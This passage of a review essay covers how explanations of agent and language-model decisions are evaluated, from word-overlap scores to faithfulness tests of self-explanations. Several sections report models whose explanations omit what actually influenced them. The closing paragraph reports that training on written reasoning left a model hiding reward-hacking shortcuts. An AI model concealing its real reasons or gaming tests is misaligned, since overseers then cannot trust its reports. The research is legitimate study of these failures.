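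Reruns like Debrief's would expose the mistake, because the robot would still turn back from a cart when no lift was nearby. Training the tree with DAgger already requires querying the agent in new states, so such a test should add little work. The reported evaluation measures only how often the trees choose the same action as the agent.

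## How the quality of explanations has been measured, from word overlap to prediction tests

Researchers could check an answer from SHRDLU or MYCIN against the goal or rule it came from. A neural network that writes its own explanations leaves no such record and may write thousands, so researchers scored the explanations with measures borrowed from machine translation. They also collected ratings from readers, tested what readers could do with an explanation and, more recently, had other language models judge the explanations. These measures often disagree because some capture similarity to a human sentence, while others capture plausibility, usefulness, or agreement with the data. Almost none of them measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the agent actually reached its decision.

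### Counting shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced the best-known score in *BLEU*, as a cheap substitute for people who judge translations. It compares a generated sentence with a reference, a sentence that a person wrote for the same input, by counting the runs of one to four words that they share:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the generated sentence that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the generated sentence is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated sentence.

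Suppose a player explains a move with "I moved left to avoid the car", and two networks each write a sentence explaining the same move.

| Matches with the reference | "I moved left to reach the car" | "I went left because a car was coming" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 4 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
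| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

The sentence about reaching the car reverses the reason and scores 0.49. The other sentence gives the right reason and scores 0, because the formula in effect multiplies the four shares and three of them are zero. Even if we count only single words, the wrong sentence wins by 0.86 to 0.38. (The fragment "I moved left to" would match perfectly on all four rows, and the brevity penalty would cut its score to 0.47.)

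Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, where chance differences in wording partly average out, and they allowed several references for each sentence. More references would raise the score of the sentence about the coming car, but they would not lower the score of the wrong one. Averaging also does not correct the score of a network that regularly gives the wrong reason in the right phrasing.

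Two later scores are more forgiving about wording. ROUGE, which Lin (2004) designed for summaries, has a version called ROUGE-L that looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the sentence about reaching the car, this series is "I moved left to the car", six words out of seven. For the other, it is "I left car", three words. METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie (2005), also matches word stems and synonyms. It combines precision P (the share of the generated words that match) and recall R (the share of the reference words that match), and gives far more weight to recall:

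METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − ½ (chunks / matches)³)

A chunk is an unbroken stretch of matching words, so the last factor penalises scattered matches. If the synonym list pairs "went" with "moved", the sentence about the coming car has four matches in two chunks.

| Score | Wrong reason, similar words | Right reason, other words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.84 | 0.53 |

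The gap narrows but the order stays the same.

Embedding scores are meant to compare meanings instead of spellings. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2020) pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities. This gives credit for "was coming" where exact matching gives none. But opposites such as "avoid" and "reach" occur in similar contexts, so their lists also tend to be similar. Since the wrong sentence also has six other words that match exactly, it would probably still score higher.

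*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, as a diagnostic tool for people developing translation systems. It did not support using BLEU to judge individual texts, to evaluate systems that do not translate, or to test scientific hypotheses. Using BLEU to score an explanation of an agent's action falls under the first two unsupported uses, and using it to claim that one explanation method is better than another usually falls under the third as well.

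Another problem with agents is that the people who write the references may not know why the agent acted. Translators have read the original text, but the observers who wrote the references for driving videos were guessing, so a perfect match would show only that a network had learned to guess as they did.

### Asking readers

Ratings do not require a reference explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offered a standard questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After using a system, people rate how much they agree with statements about its explanation, for example that it has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for their goals and helps them judge when to trust the system. The paper defines satisfaction as how much people *feel* that they understand. It distinguishes this from the goodness of an explanation, which researchers can assess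 beforehand with a checklist, and from the user's mental model, which needs a separate test.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation that reported human evaluations, and found more than 200 names for the qualities people had judged. Some papers used the same name for different qualities or different names for the same quality, and many gave no definition. Work on agents has the same problem. Kim and colleagues counted a driving explanation as correct when most judges thought it was, while Love and colleagues required the explanation to contain the cause of a situation they had staged. Both report a percentage of correct explanations, but a network that always gave the conventional reason could do well on Kim's measure and badly on Love's.

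Ratings can also rise when an explanation contains no information. Older experiments in social psychology had found that people agree to a request more often when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a prototype that recommends meals. Thirty people, in three groups, received no explanation, a real one, or a "placebic" one that looked like a reason but gave no information. For the delivery robot, a placebic explanation might be "I turned back because my program selected a new route." The placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones. Thirty people are too few to establish that the effects are equal. Still, the result makes a rise in trust poor evidence that an explanation had any content, so a study of trust needs a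 placebic group as well as a group with no explanation.

One remedy is to measure trust and understanding separately in the same study. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie) reports a study that showed people short videos of robots failing to finish an inspection. It measured how well people understood the robot's behaviour, how confident they were in that understanding, and how much they trusted the robot. With all three measures, a researcher can identify explanations that make people confident in a mistaken understanding of the robot.

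A trust questionnaire can miss an improvement in people's judgement. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model that writes plans with a conventional planning program, measuring both people's trust and how accurately they evaluated the plans. The language model's explanations made these evaluations more accurate but had little effect on trust. Letting the model refine its plans showed signs of raising trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. Whether the plans were correct mattered most for both.

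### Testing what people can do

An operator supervising a remote vehicle needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding why, and anticipating what comes next. Researchers usually measure it by stopping a mission or a recording at set moments and asking questions with known answers.

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 21 people from robotics companies and universities, most of whom knew autonomous vehicles well. The participants watched videos of simulated vehicles at sea with three kinds of explanation. Causal explanations appeared as captions, but participants had to select a question to see counterfactual ("what if?") or contrastive ("why not?") ones. They then answered multiple-choice questions about events in the video, each with three possible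 answers.

| Questions about | Causal | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| Places and nearby objects | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| Reasons for its decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| All questions | 76% | 60% | 70% |

Guessing would give 33%, and Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's awareness. Comparing the scores with guessing cannot support that conclusion, because people could also see the video, and nobody watched it without explanations. The differences between the columns are more informative, since everyone had a video. They suggest that a plain statement of the cause is best for conveying a decision, while "what if" and "why not" questions make people pay more attention to the surroundings. But each percentage in the first three rows corresponds to only 11 to 34 answers, so the pattern may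 not hold up.

Task success, such as whether people rescue the hostage, find the fault or finish the mission, is closer to what an employer cares about. Wang and colleagues measured it in the building search, and Das and colleagues in the kitchen. An empty explanation is unlikely to improve task success, but any useful information can, whether or not it explains the agent. In the building search, a robot that only said "put on your protective gear" at the right doors would have scored very well.

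Predicting the agent's next action, the test of simulatability that Madumal and colleagues used, is tied more closely to the agent. An explanation helps here only if it carries information about what this particular agent will do. Since people can often guess from common sense, the figure that matters is the gain:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

Ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring how accurately people predict a system's behavior. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict the outputs of programs that classify text and tabular data, and also rate the explanations they had read. The ratings did not predict which explanations helped people with the task. Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch with agents, between the explanations people preferred and those that helped them predict the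 agent's behavior.

A false explanation can still pass a prediction test. Suppose a delivery robot turned because of a cart near a lift, but the explanation gives the lift as the reason. That explanation would fail only if the test included situations where the lift and the cart are apart. Researchers have done this kind of counterfactual testing mostly with language models that explain their own answers.

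### Guessing a hidden decision

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) combined a satisfaction scale, a preference test and a prediction test in one study, with conflicting results. The robot in the study talks with small groups, and at each turn a neural network decides whom to address (one person or everyone) and what kind of remark to make, such as a question, an answer or an acknowledgement. The "flat" version of the network picks one of ten combinations in a single step. The hierarchical version decides in stages, for example whether to start a topic or respond, then what kind of remark to make, then whom to address.

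To explain a decision, Nigro and colleagues give GPT-5.4 decision paths, much as Zhang and colleagues did with earlier models. The paths come from one surrogate tree in the flat version and from one tree per stage in the hierarchical version. They expected explanations in stages to be easier to follow, and tested this online with 20 people and three tasks.

1. **Rating.** People watched six clips with explanations, answered questions about how clear and useful the explanations were, and filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.
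2. **Guessing the masked decision.** Four other clips stopped just before the robot spoke. People read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the addressee and the kind of remark blanked out, and had to fill in both.
3. **Choosing.** In four more clips, people guessed the decision without any explanation. They then saw the flat and hierarchical explanations side by side and picked the one that fitted the robot's behaviour better.

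| Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| The researchers' own questions | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
| Choices out of 80 | 45 | 23 | Yes |
| Guesses of the masked decision | about the same | about the same | No |

In the remaining 12 choices, people accepted both explanations 7 times and neither 5 times. The side-by-side test probably revealed a difference that the rating scales missed because each person compared two texts about the same moment. The test measured plausibility, since nobody could see how the network selected actions.

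The more worrying result is that people were no better at guessing the decision with either kind of explanation than with none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks are often reasonable at once. Their own data support this. In recordings from a shopping mall, a similar setting, their best network's first choice matched what the robot had actually done only 64% of the time. But an explanation ought to help people tell reasonable options apart. If the text gives the reasons for asking the whole group a question, a reader should be able to rule out an answer to one person.

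The test was also small. Each person guessed only two decisions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 guesses per kind. The guesses without an explanation came from different clips. A moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

Masking has its own difficulty, because an explanation can give the decision away without explaining it. "The robot will ask everyone something because it wants to ask everyone something" would be useless as an explanation, yet blanking out two labels might leave enough of the wording to guess from. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They train a second model to predict the decision and first check whether it can do so from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation "leaks". They then compute the gain in prediction separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the average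 of the two:

adjusted gain = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

A system that mostly restates its decision can therefore earn only half of the score by doing so. HiBRIDGE's participants had no measurable gain, so leakage can't have helped them much, but a positive result on a masked task would need this check.

### Language models as judges

Human studies cost money and take weeks, so many researchers now ask a language model to rate explanations, or to make the predictions that people would make. Gyevnár and colleagues did both for their driving explanations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), gave the practice much of its support. When GPT-4 chose between two chatbots' answers, it agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues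 also found that model judges could be swayed by the order of the answers and tended to favour longer ones. Both biases matter when one explanation is a terse template and the other a fluent paragraph. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, deals with the order effect, but length is harder to correct for.

Language models that agree with people about chatbot answers do not necessarily agree with them on other tasks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely by model and task, so they advise checking a model's judgements against people's on the task at hand before relying on them. Kochelka and colleagues did this for their error counts.

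*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested whether a language model can replace a human observer of a robot. The researchers asked GPT-4 how a person would see the robot's behaviour, for example whether its movements made its goal clear, in situations from five domains, and 20 people judged the same situations. GPT-4 did very well on the original questions, but its answers became unreliable when the researchers made trivial or irrelevant changes to the descriptions. Testing only the original questions would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model could replace the participants.

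The models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer such mistakes. The main limit, however, is that even a stronger model cannot determine what caused an action from a log and an explanation alone. It can check whether the two agree, and may do so more thoroughly than a person. Finding the cause requires rerunning the policy, and the evidence then comes from that experiment, even if the model runs it.

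When a prediction test uses a language model in place of a person, the score measures how useful the explanation is to the model, which may differ from how useful it is to people. A strong model may predict an agent's action so well from the state alone that no explanation can improve the result, even one that would help most people. It may also pick up a hint in a clumsy sentence that a tired operator would miss.

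### High accuracy, low preference

Gavriilidis and colleagues scored the same kind of explanation with word overlap, with a check against the data and by asking people, and the measures disagreed. Their simulated vehicles survey areas, circle waypoints and avoid obstacles. The program records the variables that affect each behaviour, such as whether a return order is active, how near an obstacle is and which way the vehicle is heading. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote questions and explanations for these states from instructions and a few examples. The researchers used the resulting 8,051 training items to fine-tune three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each.

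The table shows the average scores on test items. The prompted model had seen only two examples.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | Semantic accuracy | Semantic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Falcon, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled Mistral's BLEU score but did not change how well its output agreed with the data. Mistral had evidently learned to write more like GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose sentences served as the references. Falcon had a fifth of Mistral's BLEU score but slightly higher precision. It wrote long answers that mixed relevant facts with unnecessary ones.

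The semantic scores look for words from set vocabularies of places, states and decisions, and check whether each one also occurs in the input:

precision = correct mentions / all mentions

accuracy = (correct mentions + words that are not mentions) / all words

The accuracy formula counts every "the" and "because" as a success. Take an explanation of 40 words that mentions eight facts and gets one of them wrong. Its precision is 7/8, or 0.88, and its accuracy is (7 + 32)/40, or 0.98. These happen to be Mistral's scores, so an accuracy of 0.98 is compatible with about one unsupported mention in every explanation. (Some of these mentions may be legitimate, since the answer to a "what if" question has to name a state that is not the current one.)

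Neither score measures whether the facts are connected correctly. "The vessel is returning because the obstacle is very far away" would pass if both facts were true. The scores also don't measure whether a fact was worth stating. In one published example, the model explains that a vehicle is going home because it has visited all its waypoints, then adds that an obstacle is very far away and that there is no need to change course. The addition is true and raises the count of correct mentions, but it gives an operator more to read without helping to explain why the vehicle is going home.

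In a second study, people read a question and three explanations for each of three situations, without knowing where the explanations came from. Two came from templates written by experts, and the third came from a language model. People picked the explanation that best conveyed the robot's state, or said that all or none of them did.

| Choice | Share |
|---|---|
| An expert's template | 70% |
| The model's text | 15% |
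| Both kinds equally | 13% |
| None | 2% |

The result is weaker than it looks because people chose among two templates and one generated text, so blind choice would have picked a template two-thirds of the time. Of the 60 choices, 42 went to a template and 9 to the model. Templates therefore received 82% of the 51 choices that favored a single kind, against the 67% expected from blind choice. Each template received 21 choices on average, a little over twice as many as the generated text. The preference is probably real, but it comes from about 20 people, most of them specialists, who made three choices each.

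Gavriilidis and colleagues mention the uneven choice, and also suspect that the training texts contributed. The templates listed several possible reasons with little detail about each, the style that specialists had preferred in Chiyah Garcia's study of underwater vehicles. The model had learned its style from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not been prompted to write for vehicle operators. People may therefore have been judging which content was included, and how much, more than whether a person or a network had produced the wording.

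### Templates against generated text

A study of robot failures supports the same conclusion. LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues followed up their work on early warnings with *Templated vs. Generative* (2024), which compared fixed sentences with text from a language model. The model received the robot's behaviour tree, its current state and any violated assumptions. According to Love and colleagues, people found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templates.

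Other studies favour generated text, and the main reason seems to be the templates they used.

| Study | What the template text contained | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavriilidis and colleagues | A few reasons, chosen and worded by experts | Preference | Templates |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | Fixed sentences about robot failures | Ratings | Templates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every condition on a decision path | Prediction and preference | Generated text |
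| Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues | Every stored difference between two plans | Length and readability | Generated text |

In the first two rows, people had done the content selection in advance. When a vehicle has only a few behaviours, or a robot has a known list of faults, an engineer has time to write a good sentence for each case, and a language model can add little except unnecessary detail. In the other two rows, the template program printed everything it had, and the language model did better because it left most of that out. In *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) calculate that, at a normal speaking pace, the average template text at the highest level of detail would take 12 minutes to hear and the generated version 55 seconds, though almost any summary would take less than 12 minutes.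 They did not test either version on listeners.

Short, simple sentences score well on length and readability whether or not they are true, and people prefer explanations that seem natural. The Frogger ratings did not include a competing template that gave a reason. Zhang's prediction test is the strongest result for generated text in the table because people had to use what they had read to make predictions, but it compared a selected account with an unselected one.

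A fairer experiment would give the same facts to a template and a language model, then test both on prediction or fault-finding. If the two did equally well, a developer could choose by cost. Gavriilidis and colleagues argue that templates take a long time to write and fail when missions become complex or change, so they still favour language models in the long run. Writing rule-based generators now takes less time, however, because language models can write them, as Lango and Dušek showed. A model that answers live is most useful for questions nobody foresaw, which have no expert template to compare it with.

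## Language models that explain their own choices, 2023 to 2026

So far, the language model has explained another system's actions. Suppose instead that a language model controls the delivery robot. It reads the log as text and writes "turn back", and when a visitor asks why, it writes a sentence about the cart. Researchers call this a self-explanation. It needs no surrogate model or causal search, because the system that acted also writes the explanation.

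A language model's explanation of its own choice may not be true. The model writes it like any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, picking what is likely to follow the text so far. "Because a cart was blocking the corridor" is a likely answer whether or not the cart affected the choice, and no step checks the explanation against the actual cause. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model explaining a decision has no information about how it reached that decision, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision.

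Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can affect the decision because it becomes part of the model's input. But the decision may still depend on something the reasoning never mentions.

### Changing one factor

The basic test of faithfulness is to change one thing in the input and check whether the explanation accounts for the result. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example.

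1. **Ask a question.** Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Was this to be helpful or to take credit? The model answers "to be helpful".
2. **Change one factor.** The tester inserts a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.
3. **Ask again.** The model now answers "to take credit". Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the word made the difference.
4. **Read the new explanation.** A faithful one mentions the secrecy, for example by pointing out that hiding the work fits better with taking credit. An explanation that Jordan wanted to impress the manager might sound just as sensible, but it would leave out the word that changed the answer.

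The tester doesn't need to know why the model gave its first answer. Conversely, if the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should not have cited the secrecy as a reason.

A measure called Phi-CCT, from earlier work by Siegel and colleagues, combines the two directions over many questions. It is the correlation between whether the inserted words changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned them. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions with these results:

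| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 40 | 10 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50), or 0.6. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that mentions every inserted word or none of them would score 0.

Cheah and colleagues summarise the findings that made researchers doubt self-explanations in 2023. Atanasova and colleagues introduced tests of whether explanations mention inserted words that alter a prediction. Turpin and colleagues found that explanations left out features that had influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues deleted parts of models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the models did not reliably use that reasoning.

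Those results describe the models of 2023, and some of the tests have since become less useful. A common method plants a misleading cue in the prompt and checks whether the model reports following it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that strong models now seldom follow such cues, which leaves few cases to test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it stated that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

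An insertion test can also find only the omissions that the tester thought to look for. *Position* (2026) starts from the explanation instead. It changes the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model propose a change that would reverse its answer, then checks whether that change does reverse it.

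### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues measure whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it names the model's real criteria. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and measuring it resembles the tests in which people predicted a robot's next action. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model under test receives a description, such as that of a male patient in his forties with normal cholesterol. It decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision.
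2. A program picks another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first decision. It predicts what the first model will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides about the second patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

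NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right in 70% of cases without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three were medical, and three dealt with incomes, employees leaving their jobs, and the results of a bank's marketing. The seventh, Moral Machine, contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Mayne and colleagues used five models as predictors, including some of the 18, and averaged their results.

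Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

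The NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

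In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Models might have learned not to mention sensitive traits, so Mayne and colleagues checked whether most of these failures involved such traits. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that models often have trouble describing how they weigh ordinary evidence, and that concealed prejudice is not the main problem, at least on these questions.

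### A model's own explanation or an outsider's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model with no information about how the first model decides. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The figures are averages for the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with outside explanations | Difference in points |
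|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider cannot get from their inputs and outputs. Part of the advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that most of these models write before answering, which they can consult when explaining. But the Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

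Another possible reason requires no self-knowledge. A model that tends to give weight to cholesterol when it diagnoses will probably also mention it when asked to justify any diagnosis, including someone else's. Its explanations would then match its decisions better than an outsider's would, because both come from the same tendencies. The experiment can't distinguish this from real introspection.

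The difference is also small. Explanations from an outside model that had only the question and the answer gave predictors 88% to 95% of the gain they got from self-explanations. This supports developers using self-explanations where they are easy to produce, but it is weak evidence that self-explanations describe how the model reached its decision.

### When people make the predictions

The predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared model predictors with people, using yes/no questions that depend on general knowledge. Readers saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They predicted first without an explanation and then with one, which was either the model's chain of thought or a justification written afterwards.

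Hong and Roth created the follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote the new question. The other four made a specific change to the wording, such as asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car, or whether some birds fly instead of all birds.

In the human part of the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
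|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With explanations, people gave about 15 more correct answers out of 700, while their confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing the same question a second time, since everyone saw the version without an explanation first. Even so, an operator relying on these explanations would risk becoming much more confident while hardly becoming more accurate.

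According to their written comments, people could use an explanation when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. For a question about school lunches, one person used the model's remark that a public programme offers free or cheaper meals to pupils who qualify. People had to guess when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed. Some explanations also led people to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

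Explanations helped the language models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over the three models whose answers they predicted. The scoring probably explains part of this difference. People always had to guess, but the language models could decline when the answer didn't seem to follow, which would lower their accuracy without explanations. But the language model's yes/no predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time.

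This makes it doubtful that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured would carry over to human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model may make its prediction without using the explanation. It also cites a finding by Limpijankit and colleagues that explanations help more with tasks that need skill than with tasks that need knowledge. GPT-4's answers in Hong and Roth's study depended heavily on facts, so people might gain more from explanations of, say, a robot's choice of route, though none of these studies tested that.

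### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to faithfulness tests that alter the input. These tests assume that a model behaves consistently, responds similarly to similar prompts, and bases its answer on identifiable parts of the input, but language models often do none of these things.

The same prompt can produce inconsistent answers across runs, so a tester may blame an inserted word for a change that would have happened anyway. The best way to address this is to measure the randomness. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gave each model's most likely answer.

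| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG, given randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest must come from the explanations or from predictors that failed to use them.

Removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer. When it does, the comma was part of the cause, and an explanation that cites only the patient's age is incomplete. It is harder to tell why an inserted word changed an answer. The word "secretly" may do so through its meaning or merely by disrupting the sentence, and one insertion can't show which. A tester could compare its effect with that of several meaningless insertions in the same place.

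A model may also ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention models that still judge whether a text is positive or negative after all the words that express a feeling are removed. Deleting the words named in the explanation then changes nothing, which, as they acknowledge, can itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. This evidence is not conclusive, because when two reasons are each enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves it unchanged, as in the case that would have defeated Debrief.

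Finally, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to artificial inputs, because cutting or rewriting text can produce prompts that a model refuses to answer or patterns that it can exploit. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using real patients and employees as their altered cases. When they tried an earlier method on the breast cancer data, it generated fictional patients whose details made no medical sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues explicitly leave prediction tests out of their discussion, so their argument applies more directly to insertion and deletion than to NSG.

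In real cases, however, some features occur together, like the lift and the cart in the delivery robot's corridor, so an explanation that cites the wrong one can still lead to correct predictions. It makes sense to use both kinds of test, since their weaknesses differ.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them. A medical system, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor, who can judge those arguments without knowing how the model produced them. This approach works less well for a robot that has already acted. They also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation of a decision, so such explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

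### Rewarding accurate mentions

Cheah and colleagues used the insertion test to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each insertion was either a random word, such as an adverb, or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions in each dataset changed the model's answer, so a model could not score well by always or never mentioning them.

They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when asked to explain a decision, the models still failed to mention the influences they had learned to recognise, and often wrote that the word had not affected them.

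Reinforcement learning worked better. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Training then made explanations like the rewarded ones more likely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Random words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
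| Hints | Hints | 0.664 | 0.607 |
| Random words | Hints | 0.178 | no clear transfer |

The scores are Phi-CCT values. If Llama mentioned half of all hints, a score of 0.178 would mean that it mentioned about 59% of the hints that changed its answer and 41% of those that did not. The paper gives the same two figures for hints after both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error. The training carried over well to question sets the models had not seen, with scores of up to 0.691. It carried over poorly to a different kind of influence, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

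A developer can train a model to disclose the influence of teachers' opinions, but an agent will meet many influences that nobody thought to include in the training. This is the main obstacle to using the method for agents. Cheah and colleagues interpret Llama's result as a sign that the model had partly learned a general rule for disclosing influences. That is possible but far from established, because the evidence is one small effect in one model.

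The gains may also be smaller than they look. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered based on the models' behaviour before training, and did not update these labels. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, so some of the improvement may come from decisions changing to match the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, especially when an insertion had no effect. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but may leave out context that a reader needs.

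*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a different reward, based on how well an explanation helps an outside predictor foresee the model's behaviour. In one example, a model says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, an auditor can tell exactly which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

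### Training on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety and security for the model. Google also analysed a training run to estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, and found that the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A shortcut means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

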